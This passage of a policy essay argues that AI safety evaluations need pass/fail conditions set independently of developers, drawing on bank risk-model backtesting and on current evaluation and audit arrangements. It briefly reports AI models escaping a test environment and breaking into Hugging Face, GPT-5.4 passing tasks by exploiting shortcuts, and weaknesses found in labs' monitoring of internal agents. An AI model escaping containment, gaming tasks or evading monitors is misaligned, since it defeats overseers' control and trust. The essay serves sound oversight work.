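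An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, where there is no penalty. With five to nine it is in the yellow zone and may have to hold more capital, and with ten or more supervisors presume that the model is faulty. If exceptions are independent, the chances are:

| Share of days on which losses really stay within the bank's estimate | Average number of exceptions | Chance of the green zone |
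|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time by chance, while a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should stays in it 44% of the time. A green result is only about twice as likely for the accurate model, so it would raise confidence in the model from 50% to 67%. A longer test would separate the two better. Over 1,000 days, a limit of 15 exceptions would pass the accurate model about 95% of the time and the inaccurate one about 15% of the time. But that takes four years, and by then the bank may be trading quite different things.

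The bank writes the model, but the committee chose the measure, the period, the cut-offs and the penalties, and market prices largely determine the result. Few AI risk models face a test like this. However, the test has a gap that matters for catastrophes, because it counts exceptions without regard to their size. A loss slightly above the estimate counts the same as a loss that ruins the bank.

Banks have also had a reason to understate their risks, since a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found that when a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its own estimates more often in the following quarter. The problem was worse when the financial system was under stress, which is when accurate estimates matter most.

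Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied loans in Germany, where regulators had begun letting banks use their own models to calculate how much capital each loan required. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), they report that the banks systematically understated the risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. Losses take much longer to appear on loans than on trades, so supervisors had fewer chances to catch the error. The banks seem to have known that the understated loans were riskier than their models estimated, because they charged higher interest on them.

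## Ways to set AI pass/fail conditions independently

Bank supervisors set the cut-offs and penalties for banks' own risk models, whereas AI developers mostly set these themselves and also do most of the testing.

### Who tests AI models now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 done by others, or roughly two per card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The funding comes mainly from a small group of charities, companies and governments. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and they count a quick automated test the same as a long study with human participants.

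Outside evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers, and they usually get days rather than weeks to test it, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more access, evaluators could examine the model's internal activity or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. More time would let them rerun surprising tests, which would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

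Evaluators can test a model that anyone can download without the developer's permission. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. Testing a closed model before its release requires the developer's consent.

In 2026 some developers began offering embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its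 models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Outside findings matter less if companies don't act on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collects 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no public response in which the company credited the finding and took a specific, proportionate step. Policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

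The study can't show how often companies ignored a finding, because a company may fix a fault without saying so or without mentioning who found it. But a reader who sees outside tests in a system card can't assume that a bad result would have changed anything.

### Who words the condition

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. A company that hires an outside evaluator may still decide what gets assessed. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes confirming a developer's tests from testing the same claim by other methods. An evaluator who confirms the developer's tests can find calculation errors and weak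 reasoning, but still relies on the measure the developer chose. Using other methods lets the evaluator choose the measure, though usually not the capability threshold.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of approving the company's. OpenAI's current pilots partly do this. In one, METR will look for misbehaviour in a large training run, setting its own priorities within the run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. In another, Apollo Research will assess four claims, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would refute that, if someone has defined what counts as an attempt. Another is that "strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion", and the result depends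 on what counts as strong.

A pass/fail condition has to specify the question format and scoring method as well as the number, because these details can change the result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that a model could score 90% on a test of social bias with multiple-choice questions and 99% on the same questions without the answer options. If the condition were "at least 95%", the model would fail with the options and pass without them. Gringras used different scoring methods for the two formats, so the gap reflects the whole measuring procedure, not a change in the model.

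A pass/fail condition also has to specify how hard the testers try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raising the model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million, so a model could pass with the smaller allowance and fail with the larger one. OpenAI sensibly asks evaluators to report the claim, the allowance and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and memory, but it doesn't ask anyone to name a failing score in advance.

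### Fixing the condition early

Gringras registered the plan for the main study in advance on the Open Science Framework. The study covered six models and 60,112 scored answers. It compared models answering directly with the same models inside three kinds of scaffold (software that organises how a model works through a task). The plan defined a difference of up to 2 percentage points in either direction as too small to matter. Two scaffolds stayed within that margin on average. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

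The study also shows how a researcher can correct a mistake in a registered plan. Gringras had registered questions meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then realised that they didn't measure any safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison, so readers can see both the error and the correction. The study also shows why the plan should include the scoring rule. Using a simple keyword search to identify refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

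Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Gringras acknowledges that the study still needs outside replication because one of the tested models, Opus 4.6, helped build the testing software.

A developer can't publish a detailed biological test in advance, but it can commit to one without revealing it by publishing a dated hash of the test file. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file, so an inspector with access to the file can later confirm that it is the same one. To stop a developer from filing ten tests and showing only the one its model passed, a registry has to record how many tests each developer files for each model, and the developer has to account for all of them.

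The date a condition is registered also matters. Developers test models throughout training, so a condition registered a week before release may come after months of informative scores. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A condition meant to cover such risks must be set before the company starts using the model internally.

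### Who holds the test items

OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks, because a model may have seen published ones during training. That exposure can make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example if it has memorised the answers to a biology exam. It can also make a model look safer than it is. If a developer has trained it to refuse 500 published requests, it may refuse all of them and still answer a new one. Private tasks are especially important for tests of refusals, because this error helps a developer that wants to pass.

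The evaluator may not want to give its questions to the developer, and the developer won't usually hand over its model. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot intended to help with this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as using cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models. Such tools aren't yet easy to use. Secure enclaves, for example, still need all parties to be online at the same time.

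Keeping test items private also prevents outsiders from criticising them, so a second organisation should check them for errors. The holder can publish old items once it has replaced them.

### Who runs the test and who judges it

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not employee-like. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment except computing costs, equipment and workspace, keeps editorial control, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI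 uses only internally.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The terms are still much better than a few days of sending questions to a finished model, but OpenAI keeps several of the decisions that plants in Gujarat lost when the regulator's experiment took away their choice of auditor.

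Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, which they recommend as the next goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more private information and also looks at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The levels describe how well an auditor has checked a claim. An auditor could check a very lenient condition at level 4, so readers also need to know the condition.

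Judging a result also takes discretion, even when the result is a number. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then threw out successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The correction was reasonable, but if a safety framework had set its threshold at 8 hours, the reviewers' decisions would have determined whether the model crossed it. Such reviewers should apply written rules and shouldn't work for the developer.

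A judge must also be able to report what they learn. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but also gives the company some control over the evidence. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from the report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

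### What a failure triggers

Transluce can take disagreements over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar for all embedded assessments. They also want public reports at least quarterly, a published plan from the developer for dealing with the recommendations, and referral to a government body when other measures fail.

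These rules make a bad result harder to hide, but they mostly determine who learns of it rather than what the developer has to do about it. A bank with ten exceptions in its trading model knows that its supervisor will presume the model is faulty. For an AI test to work the same way, the test plan has to include a consequence set in advance, such as no public release until the AI model passes a new test.

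Delaying publication can also hide a failure. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is sensible when the report would reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers. But the report should still include the original result, because a model that passed only after repairs has a weaker record than one that passed the first time.

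### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to have and publish safety policies, but they leave the main condition to the developer.

| Rule | What it requires | Who chooses the failing result |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with "appropriate" access | The developer, which must justify its criteria |
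| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they set thresholds | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish their safety policies | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year | The developer |

The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means. They suggest three levels, from sending the model questions to having full access to its internal workings.

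Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers modelled it on the California and New York measures, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The annual audit covers compliance with the section that requires the framework, so an auditor could report that a developer had published its framework without determining whether its thresholds were strict enough. The developer also hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so more may follow.

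The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary framework. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House prefers the industry to police itself, and that one of its officials said the top companies first needed to agree on what they wanted. OpenAI says its new pilots fulfil commitments it made under a separate White House Accord.

Companies and officials are still arguing over who should do the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. This body could also set the pass/fail conditions, but only if governments or companies gave it that power.

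### Objections to independent conditions

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and many of the people who understand the models best work for developers. This is a good reason to share experts between organisations and let developers' staff give evidence, but a weaker reason to let the developer choose the cut-off. The cut-off sets how much extra help to a would-be attacker is tolerable. Choosing it requires knowledge of biology and security, and some judgment about what society should accept, but not knowledge of how the company trained its model.

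Secrecy is a more serious problem for testing than for setting conditions. A developer can publish a condition such as "less than 10% of the scale" without revealing anything about its model or the questions. An evaluator with detailed access, however, might leak dangerous information or reveal the model's design to a competitor. Companies in other industries manage such risks by vetting inspectors, supervising them on site and limiting what they take away.

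The speed of AI development is a harder problem. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a careful study takes three months and a developer releases a model every two months, the study will always describe an old model. Outsiders can save time by preparing the condition, tasks and staff before the model exists, but recruiting and testing people will still take weeks. Somebody then has to decide whether to delay the release or rely on faster, weaker evidence. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, so that an old pass doesn't cover a new system.

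Evaluators can also depend on developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also go easy on a company to be invited back. Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would remove that last incentive, which disclosure doesn't.

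Curi reports that White House officials and AI executives see some evaluators as too close to the companies. Others, Curi reports, have attacked evaluators for ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

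Ties to a company and fear of AI would tend to bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Suppose a worried evaluator passes 70% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones, while a friendly one passes 95% and 40%. A pass from the worried evaluator is then 14 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, compared with about 2.4 times for the friendly evaluator. A failure is about 3 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one with the worried evaluator, and 12 times as likely with the friendly one. So a developer that considers its evaluators alarmist should find their approval especially useful, and the public should take a friendly evaluator's rejection very seriously. The open letter's call for several evaluators with differing viewpoints would allow for both kinds, and using both gives readers more information than looking for someone with no opinions.

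Fixing the condition may also lead developers to train a model to do well on the measure without making it safer, and auditors to care only whether the form is complete. Changing the condition after each result would bring back the problem that fixing it was meant to solve. It is better to keep the claim and the margin fixed for a stated period and replace the tasks for every test.

The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the whole approach because it lets companies carry on until somebody else proves that a model is dangerous. That is a fair criticism of tests that a model passes whenever the evaluators find nothing, but it has less force against an equivalence test. Even an equivalence test, though, can't protect against harm that a model does during training, before the test takes place.

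### Rewriting the biological-weapons test

Suppose a developer wants to make the claim that Amazon's model passed, which is that it gives novices no material help in planning a biological attack. An independent version of the test could divide the work like this:

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The developer | States the claim, supplies the model and pays into a common fund |
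| Condition panel | Biosecurity specialists and a statistician appointed by a government institute, including someone who expects the claim to fail | Chooses the measure, the margin, the participants and the rule for combining results |
| Registrar | A public registry | Dates and seals the plan, and records every plan filed for the model |
| Custodian | An organisation cleared to hold dangerous information | Writes and keeps the tasks and marking guides |
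| Evaluator | An accredited organisation drawn at random and paid a flat fee from the fund | Recruits participants and runs the study |
| Graders | Specialists hired by the custodian | Score the plans without knowing who used the model |
| Arbiter | A statistician with no ties to the developer or the evaluator | Runs the registered analysis and declares a pass, a failure or an invalid test |
| Release authority | A regulator, or a board committee if no law applies | Enforces the consequence |

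The panel starts before the developer has any test scores for the model. It might keep Amazon's figure of 10% of the scale but use it as the margin of an equivalence test. If scores typically vary by 20% of the scale from person to person, the study needs about 69 people with the model and 69 with internet search alone. A model that gives no help would then pass about 90% of the time, and one that adds 10% would pass 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 18, which would raise a 50% belief in the claim to about 95%. A model that adds 5% would still pass about 43% of the time, so the panel has to set the margin well below the amount of help it fears.

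The panel also decides how to combine the criteria. In Amazon's study, the share of expert-level instructions exceeded its cut-off without changing the verdict. If exceeding any one cut-off had been enough to fail, the model would have failed on biology. A fairer criterion would compare that share with the internet group's, since some people might write such instructions without the model. When a model must pass every criterion, adding more makes a harmless model more likely to fail. With a 90% chance of passing each of two independent criteria, it has only an 81% chance of passing both.

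The evaluator removes the model's refusals, trains participants to use it well and asks the developer how to get the best performance from it. The report includes the developer's advice so other specialists can judge it. As a positive control, a third group of 69 uses a model the panel already knows is helpful. If that model raises scores by 15% of the scale, it has about one chance in a thousand of passing. If it passes, the arbiter declares the test invalid. A second organisation regrades one plan in five without warning.

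Unforeseen problems will come up, as they did in the laboratory trial of novices. The evaluator can then ask the arbiter for a change, and the arbiter decides without seeing how the groups are doing. The registry records the request, the reason and the date.

If the model fails, the release authority blocks public access until the developer changes the model or its safeguards and passes a new test with new tasks and participants. Retesting needs a limit because an unchanged model that adds 10% would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with a 5% error rate each. To keep the total near 5%, the panel could allow three attempts at about 1.7% each, which would require about 93 people per group instead of 69.

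The arbiter publishes the margin, the group sizes, the results on every criterion and any earlier failures, while the custodian keeps the tasks and the plans secret. The developer can publish an objection next to the verdict and ask the panel for a different margin in future tests, but the old margin still applies to the model that failed.
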